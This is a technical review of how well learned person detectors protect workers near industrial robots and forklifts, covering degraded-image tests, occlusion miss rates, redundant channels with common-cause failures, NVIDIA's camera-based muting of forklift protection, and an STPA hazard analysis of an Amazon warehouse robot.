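Kurzidem and colleagues accept that measurements alone cannot establish safety. They also want developers to define properties that the model should have, such as robustness to noise. In their example, adding a very small amount of noise to clear images must not cause more than 0.01% new errors. Developers can check this without waiting for years. But this check covers only small disturbances, and a plant will also expose the camera to blur, dust and failing lamps.

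### Blur, haze and darkness

*Putting Image Manipulations in Context* (Pezzementi, Tabor and colleagues, 2018) tested several of the best person detectors of the time on deliberately degraded images. The researchers included Philip Koopman, whose analysis of the Cruise crash appeared above. Besides making standard changes such as blur, they used depth information from stereo cameras to produce more realistic haze and defocus, since real haze hides distant objects more than near ones. In some cases, the detectors' performance collapsed after changes that a person would barely notice.

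In the worst examples for one detector, MS-CNN, moderate blur and haze lowered a person's score so far that engineers would have had to lower the threshold drastically to keep detecting that person. According to Pezzementi and colleagues, this would have increased the number of false alarms per image by three to five orders of magnitude. A robot that previously had one false alarm in 10,000 images would then have between one in every ten images and ten in every image. At 30 images a second, that is at least three false alarms a second, which would keep the robot at a standstill.

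These are selected extremes from eight-year-old detectors, so they shouldn't be taken as typical of current ones. But the underlying weakness persists. *AegisBench* (2026), an audit of detectors that search for people from the air, reports that three detectors lost at most 11% of their recall in rain but all of it in low light. People look tiny from a drone, so they are harder to detect than a worker three metres below a ceiling camera. Still, the difference between the rain and low-light results shows why "bad weather" or "poor visibility" shouldn't be treated as one condition. An ODD for an indoor robot should specify a minimum light level, and the arm should stop when the light falls below it.

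### Posture, hidden legs and wheelchairs

The misses that Kurzidem and colleagues found in their hall fall into three groups. Some people were partly or wholly hidden, for instance by a box they carried. Others were in unusual poses, such as crouching or lying on the floor. The third group is people with an unexpected appearance, for example in a fire protection suit or a uniform. The researchers don't give a miss rate for each group.

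Khoshkdahan and colleagues provide such numbers for street images. At a threshold of 0.25, their eight detectors missed 22.5% of pedestrians on average, and some features made a miss more likely:

| Feature of the pedestrian | Increase in miss rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| A hip, knee or ankle is hidden | 21.1 |
| A shoulder, elbow or wrist is hidden | 12.2 |
| An eye, an ear or the nose is hidden | 4.7 |
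| Legs straight and together, compared with apart or bent | 6.8 |
| Seen from the side, compared with from behind | 6.3 |
| Elbows straight, compared with bent | 4.9 |

The differences persisted among pedestrians more than 110 pixels tall, so distance doesn't explain them. They varied a good deal between detectors. A hidden left ankle added about 6 points for Cascade R-CNN and about 33 for YOLOv12-S.

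The result for hidden legs matters most for robots, because pallets, workbenches and conveyors hide that part of the body. On a street, people with bent knees are mostly walking, so the result for bent legs doesn't show that crouching people are easier to detect. The data provide almost no information about people squatting beside machines.

Khoshkdahan and colleagues cite a 2019 study in which detectors overlooked children about 1.3 to 1.4 times as often as adults. This hardly matters for a robot in a hall that only trained workers may enter, but it would for a cleaning robot in a shopping centre.

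Measurements on people with mobility aids are harder to interpret. For *PMMA*, Liu, Saunier and Bilodeau (2026) recorded more than 28,000 images of people with wheelchairs, walkers and canes, then trained seven detectors to sort them into nine categories. The best, YOLOX, reached a mean average precision of 49.5%, which averages precision over recall levels, categories, and stricter and looser rules for how closely a predicted box must match the real one.

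This score doesn't mean that the detector missed half of the people, and it may have found nearly everyone. The detector loses points if it labels somebody pushing a wheelchair as somebody using a walker, even though a robot that stops for any person would still have stopped. It also loses points for badly placed boxes. Kurzidem and colleagues advise against judging safety by this measure, since a high score can hide systematic misses.

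The data also have limits. Graduate students played the wheelchair and walker users, and Liu and colleagues filmed them on a single day in one car park. Since all seven detectors had been trained on such images, the test can't show how many wheelchair users an ordinary person detector would miss. A builder who expects wheelchair users near a robot would have to measure that separately.

### How far street data carry over

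The rates from street images should not go into a robot's safety calculation. A car's camera records people from roughly chest height, often from far away, and mostly while they walk. A ceiling camera in a factory shows the tops of heads and shoulders, and a worker may kneel, reach into a machine or wear a welding mask.

Orchards provide direct evidence of this problem. In *Comparing Apples and Oranges*, Pezzementi, Tabor and colleagues (2018) applied leading pedestrian detectors to video taken from a tractor and a pickup truck, and found that the detectors' success on urban data did not transfer directly. Their benchmark contains 76,000 labelled images of people, many of whom are half hidden by leaves or in unusual poses. Orchards differ from factories, but in both places people work in odd positions among things that hide them.

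Developers of robot cells still often start from general images because labelling their own is expensive. Wang and colleagues trained a detector for a camera looking straight down into the cell, using up to 2,000 pictures of people from COCO, a public collection of everyday photographs. Few everyday photographs show people from that angle. The researchers report that the system found the operator with high confidence, but a safety claim would need a much larger test in the cell itself.

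Street studies are more useful for deciding what to test. They show, for example, that a robot's test set should include people whose legs are hidden, seen from several camera angles, and that testers should report the results for these people separately. The average detection rate over all workers could be high even if the detector misses most of those standing behind the workbench.

### The remedies

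Kurzidem and colleagues chose to use several camera angles to detect hidden people and motion detection to catch unusual poses. For unfamiliar clothing, they suggest adding varied examples to the training data or using methods that help a network adapt to new conditions. They left implementing and evaluating these remedies to another round of the life cycle, so they have no figures yet for how many of the 1,897 misses the remedies would prevent.

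Using more cameras should help when a box blocks one view, but it helps less with a person in a fire protection suit, because that person looks equally unusual from all three angles.

More training data may make detection more even across people without reducing the overall miss rate. When Khoshkdahan and colleagues trained YOLOv12-S further on pedestrian images, the increase in miss rate caused by a hidden left ankle fell from about 33 to 21 percentage points at a threshold of 0.25. The overall miss rate at that threshold rose slightly, from 19.8% to 22.9%, though adjusting the threshold might change that.

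Motion detection complements a learned detector well because it doesn't depend on what a person looks like. But it can't find somebody who lies unconscious on the floor, and by itself it can't tell a worker from a cart. If the arm stops for every movement, passing carts will stop it and the builder gains nothing over a scanner. If the arm ignores any movement that the network has labelled as a cart, the fallback won't protect a worker who has been mislabelled that way. The researchers don't explain how they would combine the two outputs, although the value of the fallback depends on it.

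*Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (2026), by another group, proposes measuring the uncertainty instead. Software estimates a person's pose from two camera images, predicts how the person will move, and outputs a region that should contain the true position with a chosen probability. The robot could then keep its distance from the whole region rather than from a single estimated point. The region accounts for errors in a person's position, which the separation distance formula covers with Z_d. A separate check looks for inputs unlike the training data. If the software never detects a person, there may be no region, and the robot would depend on that check.

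If no remedy is good enough, Kurzidem and colleagues have the developers return to the safety requirement and either renegotiate it or change what the rest of the system must do. For example, the builder of this arm could use a conventional scanner to slow the arm whenever anything comes near, whether a cart or a person, and use the network only to decide whether to stop it completely. The arm would then keep working while carts pass, though more slowly, and a worker the network missed would have more time to get out of the way.

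## A two-computer safety channel: what redundancy does for a learned detector

Engineers often make a safety function more dependable by building it twice. *LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics with an ISO-Compliant Perception-Compute-Control Architecture* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype that applies this approach to a learned person detector. The prototype, from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the company SIMMIR Tech, runs the whole chain from camera image to stop signal on two small, inexpensive computers at once. The researchers aim for Category 3 of ISO 13849, in which no single fault may disable the protection, and for performance level d (PL d). They also used a large language model (LLM) to turn a safety standard into a condition that the computers can check.

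### From camera image to stop command

Each computer uses a Rockchip RK3588, a chip that combines an eight-core processor with a unit for running neural networks. The software captures an image, resizes it and puts it in a one-image queue. If the network is still processing an earlier image when a new one arrives, the new image replaces any image waiting in the queue, so outdated images don't pile up. The network draws boxes around the people it detects. A conventional program then converts the boxes into positions in the robot's workspace and calculates how far away each person is.

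If a person is inside the stop zone, the computer triggers a controlled stop. If the person is in the surrounding warning zone, the robot slows down, and if they are farther away, it runs at full speed. Before sending each result, the computer checks that the voltages it monitors are stable and the calculation finished in time. If either check fails, it sends an emergency stop command instead, so a slow calculation interrupts production rather than reducing safety. Neither check can detect that the network has missed a person.

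### A safety condition written with a language model

The language model works only at the design stage. The researchers prompt it to act as a senior functional safety expert and give it ISO 13849 and a description of the workplace. It extracts the highest speed v_max at which a person and the robot can approach each other, the signal delay T_stop, the robot's braking distance d_brake and the required diagnostic coverage. The first three go into a condition for safe operation, where d is the current distance between person and robot:

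d ≥ v_max × T_stop + 1.5 × d_brake

A conventional program evaluates this condition while the robot runs, so the language model can't introduce new errors during operation. But when translating the standard at the design stage, the model may leave out an exception or supply a plausible number that the standard doesn't contain. Both computers would then apply the same wrong rule and agree, which makes the translation a possible common cause of failure.

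An automatic check aborts the procedure if the extracted fault-tolerance requirements don't fit Category 3, but it doesn't cover the distance. Huang and colleagues also put verification criteria into the prompt and say the resulting conditions are subject to engineering verification. They don't report how often the translation was correct or what the engineers found when they reviewed it.

In the separation distance example, the person walks at 1.6 m/s and the robot moves at 1.0 m/s, reacts in 0.1 s and brakes for 0.3 s over 0.15 m. The condition requires a separation of 2.6 × 0.1 + 1.5 × 0.15 ≈ 0.49 m. But the person and the robot come 0.89 m closer before the robot stops, so they would collide if they started 0.49 m apart.

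The condition leaves out the 0.48 m that the person walks while the robot brakes. The extra 50% on the braking distance covers only 0.075 m of this. If the robot brakes at a constant rate, that margin is large enough only when the robot moves at least four times as fast as the person. The condition also omits the intrusion distance and errors in the measured positions, both of which the ISO/TS 15066 formula includes.

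The language model may not have caused this error, because the researchers' published procedure already fixes the form of the condition. The researchers also gave the model a standard for rating control systems, but the rules for separation distances are in ISO 10218. An engineer could have caught the error by working through a few cases with known answers, and this check would be a sensible requirement for any condition produced this way.

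### What the computers check about each other

The two computers have separate memory, storage and power supplies, and neither waits for the other's result. Each regularly sends the other a short signal, called a heartbeat, to show that it is still running. Each also measures voltages on the other, which can reveal a failing power supply even if the software still seems to work. The researchers introduced four kinds of fault to test these checks:

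| Fault | Time to detect it | Time to recover |
|---|---|---|
| Heartbeat lost | 52 ms | 39.6 s |
| Neural network unit hangs | 2 ms | 0.3 s |
| Supply voltage drops | 38 ms | 39.5 s |
| Sensor fault | 2,010 ms | 1.2 s |

While one computer restarts, the other continues to protect people. If each computer failed dangerously once in 10,000 hours on average, the probability that the second would fail during a 40-second restart would be about one in a million. Running briefly on one channel therefore adds little risk from hardware failure.

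The sensor fault takes two seconds to detect because the researchers chose a long threshold to avoid reacting to brief disturbances. A person walks 3.2 m in that time. The delay does no harm if the other computer has its own working camera, but if both computers depend on the same camera, neither has a current image.

Huang and colleagues don't specify which arrangement they used. They write that each computer processes the camera data independently, but they don't say whether the data come from separate cameras or whether the networks differ in design or training. They call the two-computer design symmetric and mention one type of detector and one custom dataset, so both computers probably run the same network.

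They also give no rule for when the two channels disagree about whether a person is present. They say each channel would immediately detect a "logic inconsistency" in the other, but the checks they describe cover heartbeats, voltages and timing, which can all be normal in a computer that has overlooked a worker.

They also do not explain how the machine's main controller combines the two outputs. If either computer can stop the robot, a person is in danger only when both miss that person. If the robot stops only when both detect someone, a miss by either computer puts that person in danger, so the pair is less safe than a single computer.

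### Fast responses, but no miss rate

The researchers measured the delay from camera to safety output over 10,000 cycles in three scenes:

| Scene | Average delay | Longest delay |
|---|---|---|
| One worker, clearly visible from above | 35.0 ms | 57.7 ms |
| One worker, partly hidden | 35.0 ms | 52.6 ms |
| Two or more workers | 39.5 ms | 53.9 ms |

A person walks about 9 cm during the longest delay, so the system is fast enough for many robots. The researchers treat these maximum values as upper bounds, although 10,000 cycles last only about six minutes. The time check before each output matters more, because it stops the robot if a later cycle takes too long.

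Huang and colleagues do not report a miss rate for people, even for the partly hidden worker. They argue that the safety of this function depends mainly on predictable response times. That would be reasonable for a sensor that reliably detects everyone, but the Fraunhofer detector missed one person in four in a test that included many hidden people.

The researchers report detection scores only for two additional tasks, recognising unusual objects and recognising dangerous behaviour, which they ran on a workstation instead of the two small computers. Each score is the probability that the software ranks a random abnormal example above a random normal one, so guessing would score 0.5. The average was 0.68 for objects and 0.75 for behaviour, but the score on one of the three object datasets was 0.45, slightly worse than guessing. The researchers present these as feasibility tests.

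The paper's conclusion offers "a practical implementation path" and expressly does not claim full certification, but elsewhere the paper states that the system consistently satisfies the requirements of Category 3. The tests show that the system detects four kinds of fault and can keep running through a restart. The paper doesn't report the other figures that a PL d rating requires, such as the mean time to dangerous failure, and those would rate only the hardware anyway.

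### If each channel misses one person in a thousand

Suppose each channel misses a person once in 1,000 encounters, and either channel can stop the robot. If the misses are independent, both channels miss the same person once in a million encounters (10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁶).

Now suppose that a share β of each channel's misses has a common cause that affects both. With a miss rate of p per channel, the probability that both miss is

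βp + ((1 − β)p)².

If β is 10%, this gives 10⁻⁴ + 0.8 × 10⁻⁶, or about once in 10,000 encounters. More than 99% of the joint misses then come from the common cause, so the builder gains almost nothing by reducing the other misses. If both channels run the same network on the same image, β is 100% and the second channel brings no improvement. For a robot that runs day and night and meets ten people an hour, the differences are large:

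| Relationship between the misses | Both channels miss | Average time between joint misses |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | Once in 1,000,000 encounters | 11 years |
| 10% have a common cause | Once in 10,000 | 6 weeks |
| Same network and same image | Once in 1,000 | 4 days |

Duplicated hardware works well against broken parts because a cracked solder joint on one board doesn't crack the joint on the other. But a weakness in a neural network is present in every copy. *Strategy to Increase the Safety of a DNN-based Perception for HAD Systems* (2020) traces a network's errors to the combination of such a weakness and an input that triggers it. If two copies share a camera, they receive the same triggering input, so both miss the same person and comparing the channels can't reveal the error.

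### Different networks may still miss the same people

The obvious remedy, using two different networks, may help less than one would hope. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated*, trained pairs of networks to classify handwritten letters and small photographs, then measured how often both misclassified the same image. They expressed this as a correlation ρ, which is 0 for independent errors and 1 for errors that always coincide.

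For networks trained on the same data, ρ was about 0.71 for letters and 0.74 for photographs. Training on separate data lowered it to about 0.58 and 0.65, while changing the network's architecture or starting values made hardly any difference. For small miss rates, the probability that both channels fail is about

ρp + p².

If each channel misses a person once in 1,000 encounters and the correlation between their misses is ρ = 0.58, both would miss the same person about once in 1,700 encounters. The second network would therefore prevent fewer than half of the first network's misses.

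These figures shouldn't go into a robot's safety case. The networks were simple and misclassified about 10% of the letters and 30% of the photographs, so a good person detector may behave differently. But the experiments show that separate training doesn't guarantee independent errors. The correlation was also highest for images that the networks classified with the greatest certainty, so a system that runs a second network only when the first has low certainty would miss some shared errors. Doran (2020), in *Examining Redundancy in the Context of Safe Machine Learning*, adds that most neural networks have no "don't know" output. Given an unfamiliar input, two networks will both produce an answer, and the answers may agree.

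Gottschalk and colleagues imitated separate sensors by showing networks three-dimensional digits from up to five directions. This reduced the correlation more effectively but still left it well above what independence would require. They could also train networks specifically to make different errors, but in preliminary tests this made the individual networks less accurate.

Proving independence also takes a lot of testing. To show with 95% confidence that two channels each miss fewer than one person in 1,000, testers need about 3,700 encounters without a miss for each channel. They can multiply the two rates to get a joint rate of one in a million only if they also show that the correlation between the channels' misses is extremely low. By the method of Gottschalk and colleagues, this takes roughly 3 million encounters, about as many as testing the complete system directly.

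The builders of the Shanghai prototype should therefore start by running both channels on the same labelled encounters and recording which people both miss. If the channels often miss the same people, the first things to try would be separate cameras at different angles and separately collected training images.

### Stopping for any object

Conventional presence sensing avoids the problem because it doesn't depend on recognising people. The manufacturer of a laser scanner can specify the smallest and darkest object the scanner must detect and test the scanner with such an object, but no comparable test object exists for "a person".

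The drawback is needless stops. If ten people and 60 carts pass a robot each hour and it stops for five seconds each time, the carts alone halt production for five minutes an hour. NVIDIA, the American chip maker, describes a harder case in which an automated forklift slows to a crawl or stops while loading a trailer, because its own sensors treat the cargo and trailer walls as obstacles. Some robots also have to touch things to do their work. Amit Goel, a product manager at NVIDIA, told Quartz (2026) that stopping for an obstacle is "not enough for a humanoid robot".

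Using two scanners also requires evidence that they fail independently, but most of that evidence concerns physical causes that engineers can list. The builder has to show that dust, steam, sunlight or a shared power supply won't disable both scanners, and that they won't interfere with each other's light. The scanners should cover different heights, since two that scan the same plane can miss the same people.

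### Cameras that can mute a forklift's own protection

NVIDIA's Halos for Robotics, announced in June 2026, includes a design called outside-in safety. Cameras mounted around the building feed a learned detector, which can find people hidden from the robot's own sensors by walls, loads or vehicles. If the cameras can only slow or stop the robot, they are a useful second channel. A ceiling camera may have a clear view of somebody crouching behind a pallet, and it differs from a laser scanner in both position and sensing method.

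In the trailer example, however, the cameras can also mute the forklift's own safety function. According to NVIDIA's *Integration Guide*, the software does this when the forklift is in the trailer, it has counted no people in the trailer, and no one is in a restricted area around the gate. When the detector reports someone in the restricted area, the software turns the forklift's protection back on.

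Muting the onboard protection removes the benefit of the second channel. If the cameras and the onboard sensors each miss one person in 1,000 independently, and either can stop the forklift, both miss the same person once in a million encounters. During muting, only the cameras can stop the forklift, so the rate rises to one in 1,000. NVIDIA claims that the design gives higher throughput and more reliable safety coverage than onboard sensors alone. The gain in throughput is plausible, but supporting the safety claim would require measured miss rates, which the company's description doesn't include.

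Under the published counting rule, the software adds one to the count when the detector reports a person crossing a virtual line into the trailer. If the detector misses the crossing, the count stays at zero while the person is inside, because the rule includes no later check of the trailer's interior. The restricted area gives the system another chance to detect the person on the way in, but this check relies on the same detector.

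Before an event reaches the decision software, another program combines reports from several cameras and passes on only those that meet a high confidence threshold. A high threshold is less safe than a low one for reports that a person has entered, but integrators can adjust it. A separate monitor restores the forklift's protection if a camera is blocked or the images look unfamiliar, but it may not do so when the system overlooks a worker in a clear, ordinary image.

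The decision software can run on an isolated part of NVIDIA's computer that the company rates as capable of SIL 3. As in Shanghai, good hardware makes the software more likely to apply its rule correctly but can't correct a wrong count of people.

Restarts create another risk. After certain faults, the decision software keeps the forklift's own protection on until it receives a release request. NVIDIA's *Deployment Guide* tells operators to check first that nobody is in the trailer, because the decision software "cannot see the work area". But the program that receives the decision software's commands sends a release request automatically when it restarts. If the fault has cleared, the decision software accepts the request and resets its internal state, which presumably includes the count. A worker still in the trailer might then no longer be counted, and the software could mute the protection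 the next time the forklift entered. The error would resemble the one at Ottogi SF, where a colleague reset the robot believing that everyone had left.

NVIDIA's *Release Notes* describe the Halos outside-in software as an early access release with some features unfit for production. TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company, has inspected the safety concept for trailer loading. NVIDIA runs an inspection laboratory, but robot makers must take the laboratory's certificate to an outside agency for final certification.

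A builder who uses the cameras only to add stops should test them together with the onboard sensors and count the people that both miss, including in steam, in poor light and during network failures. If the robot's own detector is also a trained network, the builder should check whether it shares training data with the cameras' detector. Cameras used for muting need a low miss rate even if there is evidence that they fail independently of the onboard sensors, because they have to protect people by themselves.

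## Amazon's warehouse robot: a hazard analysis of perception and fleet effects

Before engineers can count the people a detector misses, they have to decide which situations to test, including those in which every part of the robot works as designed. One method for finding these situations is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) published in the early 2010s. Analysts who use STPA treat safety as a control problem. They look for commands that would be dangerous in some circumstances, then ask why the machine might give them.

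Gianpiero Negri's *Runtime Safety Engineering for AI-Driven Autonomous Mobile Robots* applies STPA to a warehouse robot. Negri, who heads the robot safety centre at Amazon Robotics, presented it at an MIT workshop in March 2026.

### The robot and its operating conditions

The robot carries shelving units or single items between storage and picking stations, 24 hours a day, on a floor it shares with people. A lidar with a range of 25 m scans in all directions 30 times a second, and a forward-facing camera records colour and depth at 30 images a second. A neural network combines the data from both sensors. The robot normally travels at between 1.5 m/s and its maximum speed of 2.0 m/s.

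The robot's operational design domain (ODD) is an indoor warehouse with a structured layout and light levels of 1,000 to 10,000 lux from fluorescent and LED lamps. Pickers, maintenance staff and supervisors are always present. A zone may hold at most 40 robots. Each robot has its own processor, so its safety doesn't depend on a remote server.

Negri starts from a baseline design whose safety logic allows only normal driving or an emergency stop. He assumes that this design can't recognise out-of-distribution inputs, detect gradual changes in its data, slow down in proportion to the risk or ensure that a stop command arrives. These assumptions may not describe the robots Amazon runs today. The dangers he derives from them are hypothetical scenarios, not reported accidents.

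### From an injury to a safety requirement

In the first step of STPA, analysts state what they want to prevent. Berger's *STPA Guide* (2024) distinguishes losses, such as an injury, from hazards, which are system states that can lead to a loss and that designers can control. For each hazard, analysts write a constraint that the system must obey.

In the second step, they draw a control structure, a diagram of which parts of the system control which others and what feedback they receive. Negri's diagram has a human operator at the top, the robot's software in the middle and its sensors and motors at the bottom. Each controller acts on a process model, its stored picture of the world. Molloy and McDermid point out that decision software has to treat this picture as true because it has no other source to check it against. The motion controller can therefore follow its rules correctly and still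 drive the robot into a worker if its process model is wrong.

In the third step, analysts examine each command for four kinds of danger. Negri finds nine unsafe control actions, including one or more of each kind:

- The command is missing. The motion controller sends no stop although a worker is within braking distance.
- The command or signal does harm. Perception passes on a confident but wrong classification of an unfamiliar input.
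- The timing is wrong. The robot starts again while a worker is still 0.8 m away, because the network's confidence has recovered.
- The command lasts too long. The robot misclassifies an object and stays stopped with nobody near, which costs working time.

In the fourth step, they look for causes and write requirements. This is one complete chain from Negri's analysis:

| Element | Content |
|---|---|
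| Loss | The robot injures or kills a worker |
| Hazard | The robot touches a worker or comes too close |
| Constraint | The distance to any person always exceeds the braking distance |
| Unsafe control action | The motion controller sends no stop although a worker is within braking distance |
| Cause | The worker wears a yellow vest, unlike the people in the training data |
| Requirement | Perception detects at least 98% of hazards, tested in 50,000 scenarios |

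The constraint is too weak. If the robot brakes at 2 m/s², it needs one second and 1.0 m to stop from 2.0 m/s, and a person walking towards it covers 1.6 m in that second. Another of Negri's requirements is that the motion controller must send the stop command within 100 ms of detecting a person inside the braking distance. By then the robot can't stop in time even for someone standing still in its path. The separation distance formula avoids both problems because it accounts for the person's movement and the robot's reaction time.

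### Yellow vests

The requirement at the end of the chain doesn't address the cause, which is that the training data lacked yellow vests. A network could reach 98% in 50,000 scenarios without a single yellow vest in them. It would be more useful to require developers to collect images of any new work clothing before people wear it on site, and to require the warehouse manager to tell them about the clothing early enough to do so.

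Such a requirement is hard to derive from Negri's control structure because the structure leaves out the people who gather data and train the network. Most published analyses have the same gap. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) reviews 31 papers and lists only two that modelled development as well as operation. The paper's extension of STPA, DeepSTPA, adds control loops for preparing data, training, evaluation and deployment, so analysts can treat missing training images in the same way as a missing stop command.

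A conventional scanner that stops the robot for any object would normally detect the worker in the yellow vest too. Berger explains that STPA is a worst-case method, so analysts disregard existing safeguards because they might not work as expected. The scenario therefore shows how the robot could fail to stop, but not how likely it is to hit anyone.

### Hidden workers and new lamps

In another scenario, a second robot drives past and blocks the lidar's view for 67 ms, about two scans, just as a worker enters the hidden area. If the first robot and the worker approach each other at 2.0 and 1.6 m/s, they come 0.24 m closer in that time. That is a small distance, but the blockage could easily last longer. A robot one metre long, passing in the opposite direction at 2.0 m/s, takes a quarter of a second to go by, and the first robot and the worker would come 0.9 m closer in that time. A controller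 that treated hidden floor space as possibly occupied could slow the robot before the worker came into view.

Negri also considers a change in lighting. The lamps' colour temperature shifts from 4,000 to 5,500 kelvin, which makes the light bluer, and the network's accuracy falls from 98.2% to 91.7% over three months. Its errors become more than four times as frequent. The ODD limits the light's brightness but not its colour, so the robot stays within its stated conditions.

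Negri calls this concept drift. Strictly, concept drift means that the right answer for a given input changes, for example when a warehouse turns a forklift lane into a walkway and the correct speed in the same empty lane is lower. The new lamps change the images but not what counts as a worker, so many researchers would call this data drift. After data drift, developers can keep their old labels and add images taken in the new light, but after concept drift some of the old labels are wrong.

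Some of Negri's scenarios do involve technical problems. In one, the lidar signal slowly weakens without raising an alarm, and in another, radio interference blocks an emergency stop.

### Fifty robots where designers planned for twenty

The fleet scenario has 50 robots in a system that its designers planned for 20. The delay rises from 22 to 180 ms although no individual robot has a fault. A robot driving at 2.0 m/s and a person walking towards it at 1.6 m/s approach each other at 3.6 m/s, so the added 158 ms costs

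3.6 × 0.158 ≈ 0.57 m.

This extra delay counts as added reaction time in the separation distance formula. If the builders set the distance for a delay of 22 ms, that distance is now more than half a metre too short.

| Situation | Delay | Distance closed during the delay |
|---|---|---|
| The planned 20 robots | 22 ms | 0.08 m |
| One scene with 15 people and 8 robots | 116 ms | 0.42 m |
| 50 robots | 180 ms | 0.65 m |

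The hazard depends on how many robots share the floor, so an engineer who tested each of the 50 robots alone in an empty hall would not find the longer delay and could approve them all. The analysis therefore has to cover the whole zone, including its robots, its workers, the software that directs traffic and the manager who decides to buy more robots.

A designer can largely solve this boundary problem. The limits of the machine under ISO 12100 can include a maximum number of robots and people per zone, and engineers can test the system at that maximum. The number needs to be set carefully. Negri's ODD allows 40 robots per zone, but the scenario gives 20 as the planned number, so a zone with 30 robots would exceed the design while still being within the permitted operating conditions.

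Limiting the number of robots alone would not be enough either. In the scene with 15 people and only 8 robots, every component meets its own specification, but the total delay exceeds the 100 ms limit that Negri sets for 95% of stops.

Negri doesn't explain why adding robots would slow down each robot's onboard computer. The network may have more moving objects to track, or the robots may share a crowded radio channel. A faster processor would help in the first case but not in the second.

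Analysts can easily miss such effects when they simplify the system. Berger suggests reducing the number of machines to keep a first analysis manageable, which would hide this hazard. In *Considering human/machine interactions*, a guide to STPA for collaborative robots, Lesage cautions that splitting a large control structure into subsystems may omit effects that arise between them. *STPA and Bowtie risk analysis study for centralized and hierarchical control architectures* instead analyzes the coordination of several mobile robots.

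Even Negri's control structure covers only one robot. All nine unsafe control actions come from the software that steers it, and none concerns the decision to send another robot into a full zone. He lists integration with fleet management systems among the next steps for 2026 and 2027.

### A supervisor that can slow the robot

Negri's answer to these scenarios is a runtime safety supervisor, additional software that watches the robot while it works. It sits between the human operator and the navigation software and has three parts:

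- The monitor looks for unfamiliar inputs, drift, delays and weakening sensors.
- The state predictor runs a virtual model of the robot and its surroundings to estimate risks a little way ahead.
- The decision engine changes the robot's operating mode, reduces its speed or triggers an emergency stop.

If the monitor detects an unfamiliar input, drift or a degraded sensor, the decision engine must order a speed of at most 0.5 m/s within two seconds. Separate constraints limit the robot to 1.0 m/s within 2 m of a person and to 0.5 m/s within 1 m. The operator, who previously received only periodic logs, now gets live figures on detection coverage, response time and how well the fallback modes work.

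Slowing down is a good response because it helps even when nobody knows the cause of the problem. At constant deceleration, a robot needs one-sixteenth as much braking distance at 0.5 m/s as at 2.0 m/s. The extra delay in the fleet scenario would add 0.33 m of travel instead of 0.57 m.

But the supervisor can react to an unfamiliar input only if the monitor recognises it as unfamiliar. If the monitor also fails to flag the yellow vest, the robot keeps its speed. Negri proposes to test the response by injecting faults and requires a speed reduction in every case. However, engineers can inject only the faults they have thought of, and the yellow vest is a hazard mainly because nobody anticipated it.

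The two-second limit is also too long for some dangers. A robot moving at 2.0 m/s travels 4 m in that time, so it could hit an unfamiliar-looking worker standing 3 m ahead. The delay hardly matters for lamps that change over months.

A more sensitive monitor would raise more false alarms. If it wrongly flagged one image in 10,000 at 30 images a second, each robot would slow down needlessly about eleven times an hour, and a zone of 40 robots would have about 430 needless slowdowns an hour. The operators would probably ask for a less sensitive setting, and the monitor would then miss more inputs that really are unfamiliar.

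The proposed monitoring might also respond slowly to gradual drift. Negri proposes an investigation within 24 hours when a safety figure drops by more than 5%. If accuracy in the lighting scenario fell steadily over 90 days, it would drop below 98% after about three days but take more than two months to lose five percentage points. The monitor's own drift check might react sooner, but Negri gives no threshold for it.

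It is also unclear how the monitor could report detection coverage live. In a simulation, engineers know which hazards the robot missed, but in a working warehouse they would need separate cameras or people to check.

For lost commands, Negri proposes that the receiver confirm each message and that the sender repeat it up to three times, at intervals of 10 ms. This helps against short interference, but if the interference lasts 100 ms, the original message and all three repeats fail, and the command misses its required 50 ms deadline. A robot should therefore also stop by itself when no message has arrived for a set time. The baseline has a watchdog timer, but it doesn't trip in Negri's scenario.

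### What the 98% target would allow

A network can fail in 1,000 of the 50,000 test scenarios and still meet the coverage target. The result depends on how the engineers choose the scenarios. If people in unusual clothes appear in 1% of them, the network could miss every one of those people and still reach 99%.

The target is a share of scenarios, while a performance level (PL) is based on dangerous failures per hour, so the two can't be compared directly. If the robot missed people in 2% of real encounters and met ten people an hour, it would miss someone every five hours on average. PL d allows less than one dangerous failure in a million hours, so other safeguards would have to prevent almost all of the resulting collisions.

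Negri says the baseline design, without the supervisor, meets both the 98% target and the 100 ms limit for stops. In his own scenarios, however, the same design falls to 91.7% and takes 180 ms. It might still technically meet the stop requirement, because the 100 ms start when the robot detects the person, after any delay in perception. But then the requirement doesn't cover late recognition.

The presentation concludes that the new design satisfies all eight safety requirements. But it describes the simulation as work in progress and lists a 30-day pilot with 10 robots and a six-month field trial with 120 robots as still to be scheduled. Amazon does not appear to have published results from any of the three by early October 2026.

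The planned trials could find design errors, but they are too small to establish a high rating alone. If all 120 robots ran day and night for six months, they would accumulate about 520,000 hours. If no dangerous miss occurred in that time, engineers could be 95% confident that the rate was below about 6 per million hours, which is in the range of PL b. The 10 robots in the pilot can't reproduce a delay that appears with 50, and the field trial can only if enough robots work in the same zone.

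### Would a failure analysis find the same hazards?

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is a common form of the component failure analysis discussed for the Tempe car. *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) uses a version that scores severity, probability and detectability from 1 to 5 and multiplies the three scores, so engineers can rank what to fix first. STPA has no ranking of its own, so Berger uses the FMEA score to pick out the most critical STPA results.

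Negri claims that traditional FMEA could hardly capture two of his unsafe control actions, in which perception works from a wrong position or gives a confident wrong answer. This seems overstated, because an engineer could enter "wrong label with high confidence" as a failure mode of the network. Sulaman and colleagues note that software FMEA allows for components that behave incorrectly without failing in the usual sense.

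The crowded scene with 15 people and 8 robots is a better example of what FMEA might miss. In that scene, several delays that are acceptable on their own add up to an unacceptable one. Sulaman and colleagues acknowledge that FMEA links each effect to a single cause.

Direct comparisons suggest STPA has a modest advantage at most. Sulaman and colleagues applied FMEA to a car's collision avoidance system and got results similar to those of an earlier STPA. They assumed a simple object detection system, so the comparison doesn't show how well the methods would work on a learned detector. *A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016) reports that participants who used STPA on safety-critical software were on average 12% more effective than those who used FMEA, but took 22 minutes longer.

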